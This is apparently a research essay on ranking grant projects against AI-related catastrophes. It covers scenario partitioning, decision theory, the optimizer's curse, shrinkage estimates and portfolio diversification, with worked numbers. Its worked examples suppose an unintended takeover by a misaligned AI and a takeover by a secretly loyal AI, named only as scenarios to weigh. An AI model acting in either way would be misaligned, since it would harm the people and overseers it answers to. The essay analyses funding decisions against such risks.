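Suppose a funder splits a scenario with probability p and severity weight w into two parts, with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and weights w₁ and w₂. If the parts don't overlap and together cover the whole, then p₁ + p₂ = p. The severity of the whole is the average severity of its parts, weighted by how likely each part is:

w = (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂) / p

Multiplying both sides by p gives

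pw = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂

The left side is what the scenario contributed to expected harm before the split, and the right side is what its parts contribute afterwards. They are equal, so total expected harm stays the same. The same argument applies each time the funder splits the parts again.

This holds with or without any given project, so splitting doesn't change the project's value either. The proof requires that the parts' probabilities add up to the original future's probability and that each part has its own severity.

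### When merging goes wrong

Merging scenarios is riskier. Suppose S2, an open seizure of power, has a probability of 3% and a severity of 0.5, and S4, a takeover by a secretly loyal AI, has a probability of 2% and a severity of 1. A funder who finds them hard to tell apart merges them into one scenario with a probability of 5% and an average severity of (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 0.7.

Two new projects cost the same. Project P lowers the probability of S2 by 10 basis points, and Project Q lowers the probability of S4 by 6.

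| Project | Value with separate scenarios | Value with merged scenario |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 10 × 0.7 = 7 |
| Q | 6 × 1 = 6 | 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 |

Q is the better project, but the merged model puts P first.

The merged model had the right total before either grant, since 5% × 0.7 gives 350 basis points of harm, the same as 150 from S2 plus 200 from S4. The mistake was to keep using 0.7 afterwards. P makes only the milder kind of takeover less likely, so the average severity rises to about 0.704. Multiplying that by the new probability of 4.9% gives 345 basis points of harm, so P's correct value is 5. The funder can only calculate the 0.704 by looking at S2 and S4 separately.

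More generally, let a project lower the two probabilities by d₁ and d₂. A little algebra gives the size of the mistake:

merged value − true value = (w₁ − w₂)(p₁d₂ − p₂d₁) / p

This is zero if the parts are equally severe or if the project lowers both probabilities by the same proportion. For example, a project that lowers S2 by 6 basis points and S4 by 4 removes 2% of each, so it is worth 7 with or without the merger. Merging is safe if every project on the list meets at least one of these conditions.

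All four catastrophes originally had a weight of 1, so the funder could have merged any of them without harm. Once the weights differ, merging can distort the score of a project that targets one kind of danger more than another, as most projects do. The error can still be too small to matter. If S2 has half weight and the funder merges it with S4, the scores of A, B and D in the five-project example each shift by at most 1.5 basis points, and the order of the five stays the same.

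A broad scenario can also leave out all of a project's value. Suppose some research made a misaligned AI more likely to spare people without making a takeover any less likely. If the research moved 50 basis points of probability from extinction (weight 1) to survival under AI rule (weight 0.6), it would be worth 20 basis points, nearly as much as Project A. But it would score zero if S1 had only a single entry, because a takeover would be just as likely as before.

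### The same problem in decision theory

In decision theory, a *partition* is a set of possibilities that don't overlap and leave nothing out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls an act's expected utility *partition invariant* if it is the same under all partitions, and treats this property as vital. Without it, two accurate descriptions of the same decision could lead to different recommendations.

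The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a theory in 1965 that has this property. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the desirability of a proposition p is

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

The pᵢ are the different ways in which p could be true, and P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of each one given p. If p is "it rains", the pᵢ could be "it rains and we go to the beach" and "it rains and we stay at home", or a long list of rainfall rates. They don't have to be final outcomes, because we can break each pᵢ down further with the same formula and get the same result for p, as the proof above shows.

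If p is "the funder pays for Project P", Jeffrey's formula uses the mix of takeovers that would remain after the grant, so it gives the merged scenario a severity of 0.704 instead of 0.7.

Leonard Savage's older and better-known theory, from 1954, is stricter. It requires states of the world that the decision-maker can't influence, and outcomes that include everything that affects their value. "I drink lemonade this weekend" is an incomplete outcome if lemonade is better in hot weather, because it doesn't mention the weather. "An AI takes over" is too vague for the same reason. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't use "I live to 80" as a state, because quitting changes its probability. A funder's scenarios can't be states either, because the grants are meant to change their probabilities.

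The encyclopedia's example of a student shows what goes wrong if someone ignores this. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. A funder who treated "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" as fixed states, with probabilities of 15% and 85%, would likewise conclude that every grant is a waste of money.

Under Jeffrey's formula, the student should study, but the formula's conditional probabilities also reflect correlations that the act doesn't cause. Suppose a foundation makes more safety grants in years when the danger looks greater. Making more grants would then be evidence of danger, and the formula could count that against making them. *Causal decision theory* is an attempt to count only an act's effects.

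David Lewis gave his version in *Causal decision theory* (1981). He noticed that a simple formula, which multiplies the probability of each state by the utility of the act in that state, depends on how one chooses the states. His solution was to allow only one kind of partition, made up of *dependency hypotheses*. Each of these is a full account of how the things someone cares about do and don't depend on what they do now. For Project A and scenario S1, a much simplified list would be:

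- The AI takes over whether or not the funder pays for A (7.8%).
- The AI takes over unless the funder pays for A (0.2%).
- The AI doesn't take over either way (92%).

The grant makes a difference only in the second case, so its value in S1 is 0.2%, or 20 basis points.

Other theorists changed the formula so that it works with any partition. The philosopher James Joyce replaced the utility of an act in a broad state with the average utility of the fully specific futures that state contains, weighted by the probability each would have if the person performed the act. Howard Sobel proved a similar result. Their formulas let a funder use broad scenarios, but someone still has to know which specific futures each scenario contains and how a grant would change their probabilities.

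Lewis also described when broad states are harmless. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains that he called a partition *rich* if, once we know the act and the state, learning which dependency hypothesis is true wouldn't change how good the result is. The merged takeover scenario fails this test when its parts differ in severity, because learning what P and Q prevent would change which kind of takeover we expect.

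### Small worlds

Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage called it "utterly ridiculous" to use his own theory outside a *small world*. In a small world, people can work out in advance what they would believe and do after every possible discovery. They can then compare those answers and revise their first guesses until they are all consistent. Savage revised his own answers when the economist Maurice Allais caught him responding inconsistently to a puzzle about lotteries.

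Nobody can do this for the whole future of AI. A funder has to use a small model and hope it gives the same ranking as a complete one would.

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give two conditions that are together enough to guarantee this. The first concerns how the value of the things in the model combines with the value of the things left out:

u = uᵣ + uₒ + k·uᵣ·uₒ

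Here uᵣ is the value of what the decision-maker considers, uₒ is the value of what they omit, and k is a constant subject to some technical limits. The second condition is that the uncertainties in the model are independent of the omitted ones. If k is zero, so that the two values simply add up, the decision-maker doesn't need the second condition.

For example, suppose the funder's model omits a 20% chance of a nuclear war that would halve the value of whatever future we get. If the war has nothing to do with AI, including it would lower every project's value by 10%. Project A would fall from 22 to 19.8 basis points and B from 24 to 21.6, but the order would be the same.

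Grant and Quiggin also assume that the choices being compared don't affect anything outside the model. Project D, which puts checks on government use of AI, might well affect the chance of a nuclear war. If so, the model is too small to rank D properly, though it may be good enough to compare A with E.

### Equal probabilities for whatever is on the list

When people have no idea how likely each possibility is, they sometimes give them all the same probability, a method known as the *Laplace Rule*. The experiments on probability judgment suggest that even people with some evidence lean toward equal probabilities. The ranking of interventions then depends on how the list divides up the possibilities.

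Go back to the five projects with all severities at 1, and suppose that experts state each project's effect as a share of each risk. Project A, for instance, removes 2.5% of S1 and 1% of S4. The funder accepts a total risk of 15% but doesn't know how to divide it, so each of the four scenarios gets 3.75%. A colleague then replaces S1 with four different routes to an unintended takeover. The list now has seven entries, which get about 2.1% each. (Each project removes the same share of every route as it did of S1.)

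| Project | Original probabilities | Equal shares, four entries | Equal shares, S1 split into four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 13.1 | 23.6 |
| B | 24 | 30.6 | 23.9 |
| C | 14 | 26.3 | 15.0 |
| D | 15 | 20.6 | 11.8 |
| E | 18 | 8.4 | 19.3 |
| Best three | B, A, E | B, C, D | B, A, E |

The colleague's edit moves $20 million out of misuse safeguards and government oversight and into alignment research. It restores the original choice only by chance. If the colleague had split the pandemic scenario into four instead, the funder would have picked C, B and D.

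A funder might look for a better rule to use without probabilities. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that every plausible rule has the same weakness. A version of his proof uses three options, where higher numbers are better:

| Option | State 1 | State 2a | State 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

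Suppose 2a and 2b began as a single state 2. X then gave 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and Y gave the reverse. Nothing made one state seem more likely than the other, so X and Y were equally good. If splitting a state makes no difference, they are still equally good. But swapping states 1 and 2b turns Y into Z, so Y and Z are equally good by the same reasoning. X must then be as good as Z, which can't be right, because Z is better than X in state 2a and no worse in the other states.

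To deny that splitting matters, someone would have to give up a very attractive principle. They could reject the claim that Z beats X, for example, or let a third option change how two others compare. Gustafsson concludes that it is more plausible to accept that it does.

He considers the principle that two states should count as different only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. This would probably create an enormous number of states. A funder could shorten the list of states by considering only the projects that have applied, but then a new application could change that list, and with it the ranking of the earlier projects.

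The theorem is about people who have no probabilities. A funder with real evidence that S1 has a probability of 8% can split it into four parts that add up to 8%, and the ranking won't change. But such evidence is scarce, and dividing futures more finely makes the problem worse when the funder gives every new entry its own share of probability.

Consistency checks help more, though they don't remove the dependence. An expert could estimate S1 as a whole one week and its four routes the next. If the answers are 8% and 12%, at least one is wrong, and the expert has to reconsider. But 8%, 10% and 12% can all be made consistent, and the check doesn't show which is closest to the truth. As Binmore stresses, Savage's axioms concern consistency, not accuracy. A funder could also average estimates from several lists drawn up by different people, which would reduce the effect of any one list, but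 the average would still depend on which lists went into it.

### Scenarios nobody has listed

The statistician George Barnard put a related problem to Savage in a discussion published in 1962 as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*. He pointed out that probabilities add up to one only if someone has taken all the possibilities into account. In the five-project example, any catastrophe that nobody has thought of falls in the remaining 85%, which is assigned a severity of zero.

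*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes that when someone thinks of a genuinely new possibility, it should take probability from all the old ones in proportion, so the ratios between them don't change. If a fifth catastrophe gets 5%, for example, S1 falls from 8% to 7.6% and S2 from 3% to 2.85%. If the discovery only divides an old entry more finely, the new parts share that entry's probability, as in the proof about splitting.

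If each project removes a fixed share of each risk and none of them affects the new catastrophe, proportional shrinking would lower every score by 5% and leave the ranking unchanged. Taking the whole 5% out of the harmless 85% would also preserve the ranking, because the scores wouldn't change.

But some discoveries should change the ratios. A funder who first hears of secret loyalties may decide that some of the takeovers it had imagined as accidents would really be deliberate. S1 should then shrink more than S2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers have criticized the proportional rule, including Anna Mahtani and, in joint work, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson.

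Discoveries can also reveal an unknown effect of something people already do. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about yellow fever, but not that mosquitoes carried it, so they could not have foreseen the harm by weighing the outcomes they had in mind, however carefully.

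A funder can prepare for unknown dangers by adding an "everything else" entry. *Awareness of unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) supports this idea by modeling people who have beliefs about how likely they are to discover something they can't now imagine, and who assign a utility to it. Simon Grant and John Quiggin have suggested basing such judgments on past surprises. A funder could count how many of today's main worries are missing from risk lists made ten years ago.

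The hard part of ranking projects is deciding how much each one would lower the risk of "everything else". Suppose "everything else" has a probability of 5% and a severity of 1. Project E (the second alignment project) beats D by 18 basis points to 15 on the listed scenarios. D would overtake E if it removed just over 3 basis points more of the unlisted risk than E does, which is about 0.6% of that risk. Someone who believes that accountable governments cope better with surprises will think this likely, while someone who expects most surprises to come from misaligned AI will think the opposite, and neither has much evidence.

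More detailed lists shrink the "everything else" entry but never empty it. Comparing lists that two teams made independently is probably the best remedy for omissions. If each team found nearly everything the other found, there may not be much left to find, although teams that have read the same papers will tend to miss the same things. Consistency checks help least, because a set of probabilities can be consistent and still omit the most important danger.

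### Where catastrophe begins

A threshold for catastrophe is an extreme case of merging, because it assigns a severity of 1 to every future above it and 0 to every future below it.

Suppose AI-assisted pandemics come in two sizes, with severities of 0.6 and 0.2. Project J lowers the chance of the larger kind by 5 basis points, and Project K lowers the chance of the smaller kind by 12. Multiplying each reduction by severity gives their true values, 3 for J and 2.4 for K. If the funder counts only harms above 0.5 as catastrophes, J scores 5 and K scores 0. If the funder lowers that threshold to 0.1, J still scores 5 but K scores 12, so changing the definition of "catastrophe" reverses the ranking.

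Finer description works well here because severity weights remove the threshold, and the weights don't have to be very fine. A funder could sort all futures into ten equal bands of severity between 0 and 1 and use the middle of each band as the weight. No future's weight would be off by more than 0.05, so the estimated value of a project that moved 10 basis points of probability from one of these futures to a harmless one (weighted exactly zero) would be off by at most half a basis point. Doubling the number of bands would halve that error. If two projects still swap places when the funder moves the edges of the bands, their values are too close to rank reliably.

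But some people want a threshold for moral reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes *lexicographic* theories, which Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel have defended as a way to make the precautionary principle precise. These theories put avoiding catastrophe first and use lesser harms only to break ties. A funder who held such a theory and set the threshold at 0.5 would prefer a project that lowered the chance of the larger pandemic by a thousandth of a basis point to one that prevented every smaller pandemic.

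Stefánsson objects that such theories are far too sensitive to trivial differences when harm comes in degrees, as it does in public health. Ordinary behavior also counts against absolute priority, since people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 will still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Steel, Bartha and DesRoches have replied to Stefánsson, and the encyclopedia notes that a lexicographic rule might be useful in practice to people with little information. For anyone who accepts such a rule, the ranking still depends on where the line falls, even with finer descriptions or an average over several thresholds, because the line's position is part of what they value. They can at least check how many grants would change if the line moved.

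### What counts as one project

Applicants usually decide where one project ends and another begins, and they can raise a weak project's rank by combining it with a strong one. Suppose a research centre asks for $10 million. One of its teams costs $4 million and prevents 16 basis points of harm. The other costs $6 million and prevents 3. Together they prevent 1.9 basis points per million dollars, which puts the centre between A (2.2) and E (1.8) on the original list. A funder with $30 million would therefore pay for B, A and the centre, and prevent 65 basis points.

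If the teams had applied separately, the first would have ranked first, at 4 basis points per million dollars, and the second would have come last, at 0.5. The funder would have paid for the first team, B and A, and had $6 million left for part of E. If 60% of E's cost buys 60% of its benefit, the total would be 16 + 24 + 22 + 10.8 = 72.8 basis points.

Bundling can also hurt the strong team. If the second team cost $8 million and prevented 2 basis points, the centre as a whole would prevent only 1.5 basis points per million dollars. E would rank above it, and the best team on the list would get no funding.

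The value per dollar of a bundle is the average of its parts, weighted by their costs:

m = (c₁m₁ + c₂m₂) / (c₁ + c₂)

This is the formula for the severity of a merged scenario, with costs in place of probabilities. Bundling independent parts is harmless if they have the same value per dollar. It is also harmless if both are above the funding bar or both are below it, because the funder would have made the same decision about each part separately.

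Some projects depend on each other, like the test for secret loyalties and the legal work to make companies use it, so splitting everything into the smallest possible pieces doesn't solve the problem.

The ranking would not depend on how projects are divided if the funder knew the value of every combination of parts and could pay for any combination. There are usually too many combinations to check, but the funder can ask each applicant what the parts would achieve alone and together. If the whole is worth more than the sum of its parts, there is a reason to keep them together, and if it is worth the same, the funder can rank them separately. The ranking then depends less on how projects are divided, provided applicants answer honestly.

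Another partial remedy is to draw curves that show how useful each further dollar would be, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators do. A good curve for the research centre would show that each dollar adds a lot up to $4 million and almost nothing after that, so the funder would stop at $4 million. But this assumes that the centre spends the first $4 million on its better team. The funder can restrict the grant to that team, though the centre may then move its own unrestricted money to the other one.

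## What happens when the estimates are wrong?

In the five-project example, Project B (information security) beats Project A (alignment research) by 24 basis points to 22. Nobody can measure real projects that finely, and even the size of a single risk can be uncertain by a factor of thousands.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimated the chance of human extinction from biological weapons in three ways. The first used an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where participants gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, or roughly 1 in 4,600 a year. The second, based on studies of laboratory accidents, was between 1.6 in 100 million and 8 in 10 million a year. It assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in existential catastrophe, a figure Millett and Snyder-Beattie call "somewhat arbitrary".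 The third, extrapolated from the death tolls of past terrorist attacks, was 1.4 in a million a year. The survey estimate is more than 10,000 times the low end of the laboratory-accident estimate.

### What does a basis point cost?

Estimates of what projects achieve are no more reliable. Nuño Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026) gives prices per basis point that he worked out a few years earlier for SoGive, which advises donors. He calls this "very old work", and one of his sources on the size of the AI safety field dates from 2022, so the figures are not a reliable guide to current prices.

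Sempere gets his most ambitious threshold by supposing that everyone who funds work on existential risk spends all their money and brings the risk down to zero. If they had $6 billion and the risk was 15%, they would pay $4 million for each of the 1,500 basis points. Sempere used ranges of $3–15 billion and 7–30%, which gave an average of about $5.4 million. He thinks funders should be eager to support anything cheaper. At the other extreme, he would reject any project that cost more than about $3 billion per basis point, a figure he got by imagining a worldwide effort that employed 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years. The two thresholds are more than 500 times apart, so many real proposals will fall between them. (The five invented projects are far better than any of this. B costs about $0.4 million per basis point.)

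For technical AI safety research, Sempere assumed the field had so far reduced existential risk by between 1 and 200 basis points. He also assumed it employed 300 to 10,000 people, who cost $70,000–150,000 a year each and had worked in it for three to seven years on average. The resulting median cost was $26.7 million per basis point, and the mean was about $94 billion.

The mean is so much higher because the calculation divides by the amount of risk reduced, which could be almost nothing. Suppose a field has spent $1 billion and is equally likely to have reduced risk by 200, 10, or 0.001 basis points. The cost per basis point is then $5 million, $100 million, or $1 trillion. The median is $100 million, but the mean is about $333 billion, nearly all of it from the last case. In Sempere's simulation, the standard deviation is about 750 times the mean, which suggests a few extreme draws produced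 most of the mean.

A funder who wants to reduce expected harm should ignore that mean, which averages dollars per basis point, and use the average number of basis points per dollar instead. In the invented case, $1 billion buys 70 basis points on average, or one for every $14 million. Sempere's table also gives this average as 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or one for about $7.4 million. The same simulation can therefore support a price of $7.4 million, $26.7 million or $94 billion per basis point, depending on which average someone quotes.

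The inputs are also open to dispute. SoGive added a note that the field might be smaller than Sempere assumed and might have reduced more risk. Sempere counted only the field's benefits, though he thought the field might have done harm overall by showing less scrupulous people how powerful AI could become.

Some of the disagreement over prices comes from people answering different questions. The earlier figures Sempere collected range from under $5 million to more than $70 billion per basis point, and some of the highest are estimates of what a basis point would be *worth* if funders paid as much per life as they pay in global health. A funding bar should depend on what the best alternative costs. Sempere once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but he wouldn't pay that when excellent ones cost less than $500.

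In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Laura Duffy modelled twelve hypothetical projects that lowered existential risk by 0.2 to 567 basis points per billion dollars. She judged the top three implausible. Because the estimates were imprecise, she counted two options as competitive unless one was at least ten times as good as the other. By that standard, all five projects in the example are tied.

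### Why the top project tends to disappoint

Ranking adds its own bias, because a project is more likely to reach the top if someone has overestimated its value. The top-ranked project will therefore usually turn out to be worth less than estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, reproduced in the forum wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is right on average but has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks the top option will, on average, be disappointed by that amount. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to some of their figures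 that the disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are far apart. Errors are then less likely to decide which option ranks first.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse doesn't mean the optimiser is choosing badly. If every estimate is equally reliable, the top project is still the best bet, and the funder has only overestimated its value. A funder could accept that error, except when comparing the project with an outside standard such as a funding bar.

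The problem gets worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose ten projects are each worth 20 basis points, with a typical estimation error of 2, and ten more are each worth 15, with a typical error of 10. The highest estimate among the better projects will average about 23, and the highest among the worse ones about 30, so a funder who picks the project with the highest estimate will usually pick one of the worse ones. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that this affects comparisons between causes, since the value of AI safety research is much more uncertain than the short-term benefit of giving poor people cash.

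### Pulling an estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, meaning what the funder would have believed about the project before seeing the estimate. Let *v* be the project's true value and *x* the estimate. Suppose the true values of comparable projects follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the errors follow one with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Given the estimate, the probability of each possible *v* is proportional to

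exp[ −(v − μ)² / 2τ² − (x − v)² / 2σ² ]

This is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(v − μ) / τ² = (x − v) / σ²

and solving for *v* gives the corrected estimate:

v = μ + k(x − μ), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The funder keeps only a fraction *k* of the gap between the estimate and the prior mean, and *k* gets smaller as the error gets larger.

Suppose comparable projects have a mean of 10 basis points and a standard deviation of 5. The typical error is 10 for B's estimate, perhaps because B's effects are spread over four scenarios, and 5 for the other estimates. Then *k* is 25/125 = 0.2 for B and 25/50 = 0.5 for the rest.

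| Project | Estimate | Typical error | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: alignment research | 22 | 5 | 16 |
| E: a second alignment project | 18 | 5 | 14 |
| B: information security | 24 | 10 | 12.8 |
| D: checks on government use of AI | 15 | 5 | 12.5 |
| C: misuse safeguards | 14 | 5 | 12 |

B drops from first place to third. A funder with $30 million would still choose A, E and B, but B ranks only narrowly ahead of D. If D's typical error were 3 instead of 5, its corrected estimate would be 13.7 and D would replace B.

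If all the estimates were equally reliable, the correction would shrink the gaps between projects without changing their order. It helps most when some estimates are more reliable than others. In *Optimal strategies for selecting project portfolios using uncertain value estimates*, Vilkkumaa, Liesiö and Salo (2014) showed that it raises both the expected value of the chosen projects and the expected number of them that belonged in the set.

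When estimates span several powers of ten, a funder can apply the formula to their logarithms. Suppose comparable projects centre on $100 million per basis point, give or take a factor of ten, and a new proposal's estimate is $1 million per basis point. If that estimate could also be wrong by a factor of ten, *k* is 0.5 and the corrected estimate is $10 million, halfway between the two figures on a logarithmic scale.

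### Comparable to what?

The prior comes from a group of comparable projects, which somebody has to choose. If the funder compares B with other information security projects, and these have a mean of 16 instead of 10, B's corrected estimate is 16 + 0.2 × 8 = 17.6, which puts B ahead of A again. With a standard deviation of 5, B beats A whenever the mean of B's comparison group is above 14.

A marginal ranking doesn't get rid of grouping entirely. Once the values are fixed, the ranking doesn't depend on how risks are divided into categories, but a funder who used risk categories as comparison groups would let those categories affect the values themselves. The choice of comparison group matters most for the least reliable estimates. Raising the prior mean by 1 raises A's score by 0.5, but it raises B's by 0.8 because B's estimate is less reliable.

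Part of the prior can come from data. In 2007, Gelman and two colleagues studied *hierarchical* models, which derive the prior from the whole set of estimates. For instance, if a group's estimates have a variance of 50 and errors account for 25 of that, the true values have a variance of about 25, or a standard deviation of about 5. This still requires a group of estimates and some idea of how large their errors are. An evaluator of health charities can check past estimates against trials, but there is no record of prevented AI takeovers to check estimates against.

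The comparison groups don't have to match the categories of risk. An estimate's typical error probably depends more on the kind of work and evidence than on the kind of catastrophe. A lobbying campaign against AI-enabled coups may have more in common with one for pandemic safeguards than with a technical test for secret loyalties. A funder could also calculate each score with several reasonable groups. If B ranks first with one group and third with another, the funder at least knows that B's rank depends on a judgement about what it resembles.

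### Does uncertainty cancel within a category?

One argument for category budgets is that they spare the funder the least reliable comparisons. A reader made a version of this argument in a comment on Rethink Priorities' 2025 study of prioritisation. Suppose a chicken's welfare very probably counts for between 1% and 90% as much as a human's. That uncertainty matters a great deal when we compare a campaign for chickens with a health programme for people, but not when we compare two campaigns for chickens, because the same unknown number multiplies both. The reader added that the better of two projects on AI risk often stays the better one whether advanced AI is 5 or 50 years away.

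The same thing happens in the five-project example if the probability of S1, an unintended AI takeover, could be anywhere between 4% and 16%. Each project still removes the same share of that probability (2.5% for A, 2.25% for E and 1% for B). A beats E across the whole range, by 12 to 9 at 4% and 42 to 36 at 16%. But D doesn't affect S1 and always scores 15, so it beats both alignment projects at 4% and loses to both at 16%.

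One of the researchers replied that if people don't know how to compare two things, deciding to focus on one leaves them just as uncertain. That seems right, because a funder who gives misalignment and power concentration $10 million each has still decided how much alignment research to give up for government oversight, and whether this was wise depends on the probability of S1. The researcher added that a dislike of uncertainty doesn't clearly favour staying within one cause, since the most dependable projects may be spread across several causes.

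Uncertainty also cancels when two projects share the same unknown, whatever their labels. *What does good look like for longtermism*, a companion piece to Sempere's thresholds, equates one basis point of existential risk with saving between 8 × 10⁵ and 5 × 10⁵¹ lives, depending on how many morally valuable beings the universe could hold. That range spans 46 powers of ten, but it doesn't affect a comparison between an alignment project and a project against coups if both protect the same future. It does affect a comparison between either project and one whose main benefit is preventing pandemics that humanity would survive.

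A better argument for budgets is that shared unknowns make mistakes arrive together. If the funder has overestimated S1, it has overrated every alignment project at once, and a single list may fill up with them. Here is what different choices achieve, in basis points, if the true probability of S1 is 4%, 8% or 16%:

| Projects funded | S1 is 4% | S1 is 8% | S1 is 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, E (the original ranking) | 41 | 64 | 110 |
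| A, C, D (budgets with the familiar labels) | 41 | 51 | 71 |
| B, A, D | 47 | 61 | 89 |
| B, C, D | 49 | 53 | 61 |

If S1 is only 4%, the ranking's choice of B, A and E does badly, but the category budgets' choice of A, C and D does no better. A, C and D are better only if S1 is below 4%, which is less than half the funder's estimate. An error that large is quite possible in a field where estimates of one risk can differ ten-thousandfold. Even if S1 were that low, B, C and D would protect better than either set, and a misalignment budget rules out that combination by reserving money for an alignment project.

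### Limiting the weight of any one model

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), co-founder Holden Karnofsky makes a more general case for limits. In *sequence thinking*, people use one model, make a best guess at every step and accept the result. In *cluster thinking*, they look at a decision from several perspectives and limit the influence of each according to its *robustness*, roughly the chance that its conclusion would stay the same with more information and better reasoning.

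Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards space colonisation. A sequence thinker might cut the space charity's estimated value by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, each for a different doubt. These cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, but the space charity can still win if the original number was big enough. A cluster thinker would treat the calculation as one weak argument for the space charity. They would probably choose the vaccination charity because it has a stronger organisation and more support from experts, and charities of its type have a better track record.

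Karnofsky mainly worries that one missing or badly estimated number can ruin a long chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson argued for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, from ten propositions that he thought were each 50–80% likely. If the probability of one were really 1 in 100,000, the argument would fail. Karnofsky also points out that successful forecasters in finance and politics combine several models without letting any one dominate. For that reason, a commenter on *The best cause will disappoint you* prefers cluster thinking to correcting estimates towards a prior.

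That evidence comes from fields where forecasters find out whether they were right, so it applies only loosely to AI takeover. Cluster thinking can also give strange results, as Karnofsky admits. Someone using it might give "this charity is better run" the same weight as "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important". They also have to decide what counts as one perspective. If a funder splits "experts like it" into "academics like it" and "people at AI companies like it", and weights each separately, the same opinion may count twice.

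None of this requires category budgets, because the perspectives apply to every project. A funder could limit its harm model's influence across the whole list and also consider team quality and outside experts' opinions. Karnofsky still values sequence thinking for discovering ideas, because it makes assumptions visible and can lead from a surprising number to an unexpected conclusion.

### Equal division as a rival

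Investors also have to choose between optimising with poor estimates and spreading their money evenly. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) used seven sets of market data to compare 14 optimising models with the *1/N rule*, which puts an equal share into each of the N assets. None of the models consistently beat the rule on return for the risk taken, value to a cautious investor, or amount of trading. Investors typically base their estimates on 60 or 120 months of data. With figures typical of the US stock market, the basic model would need about 3,000 months (250 years) to outperform the rule with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

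The 2006 draft of *1/N* shows by example how a small error can do so much damage. Two assets each have an expected return of 8%, carry the same risk, and move almost exactly together. Under the model, an investor who mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9% would put 635% of their money into it and −535% into the second, which means selling borrowed shares of it.

A funder can't make negative grants, so it can't go that far wrong. But when DeMiguel and colleagues banned negative holdings, the models' risk-adjusted returns improved only modestly. The Bayesian models they tested, which pull estimates towards a prior much as Smith and Winkler recommend, didn't consistently beat equal division either. The correction works when the prior and the error sizes are right, but people have to estimate those too.

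Later results are slightly more favourable to optimisation. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the tests with 20 more years of data. Again, no model beat equal division on every dataset and measure, but more models beat it in at least one case. On one set of 24 assets, the basic model's return relative to risk was more than twice that of equal division. Vanderveken, Lassance and Vrins (2025), in *Optimal Portfolio Size under Parameter Uncertainty*, choose the number of assets before optimising, which leaves fewer quantities to estimate and makes the portfolio more robust.

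Equal division does best when the options are about equally good. DeMiguel and colleagues simulated a market of ten assets in which equal division came close to the optimum, and 360 months of data weren't enough for the basic model to beat it. When they made equal division much worse than the optimum, 360 months were enough. Competition among investors tends to remove obvious bargains from the stock market, but no similar process evens out the value of grants. Investors also benefit from diversification because they dislike risk, whereas a funder who minimises expected harm gains nothing from a steadier result.

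In the five-project example, giving $6 million to each project would cut expected harm by about 56 basis points, if 60% of the money buys 60% of the benefit. The ranking would cut it by 64, so equal division loses little. But if project B's benefit were ten times as large, equal division would cut expected harm by 185 basis points and the ranking by 280.

Equal division also depends on what the funder counts as one item. If A and E apply as a single alignment programme, there are four items instead of five, and alignment research gets $7.5 million instead of $12 million. *Properties of the most diversified portfolio*, by Choueifaty, Froidure and Reynier, includes this case in its invariance rules for building unbiased portfolios: listing the same asset twice shouldn't change the result. Equal weighting breaks that rule, and giving every risk category the same budget has the same problem.

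### Protection without risk categories

A cap on each project is the simplest alternative. If no project may receive more than $7.5 million, the funder gives that amount to B, A, E and D. If the estimates are right, this achieves about 59 basis points, about 5 fewer than without the cap. The cap limits the damage from one badly overrated project. An applicant could get around it by splitting a project in two, so it should probably apply to organisations as well.

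Caps on projects don't protect against shared mistakes, because ten alignment projects could each stay under the cap while all depending on the same estimate of S1. A funder could instead limit the share of the total benefit that depends on any one uncertain estimate. For example, 46 of the 64 basis points from B, A and E depend on S1. If the limit is half, the best allowed set is B, A and D, where 28 of the 61 basis points depend on S1. Compared with B, A and E, this set yields 3 basis points less if the estimates are right, 6 more if S1 is really 4%, and 21 less if S1 is really 16%.

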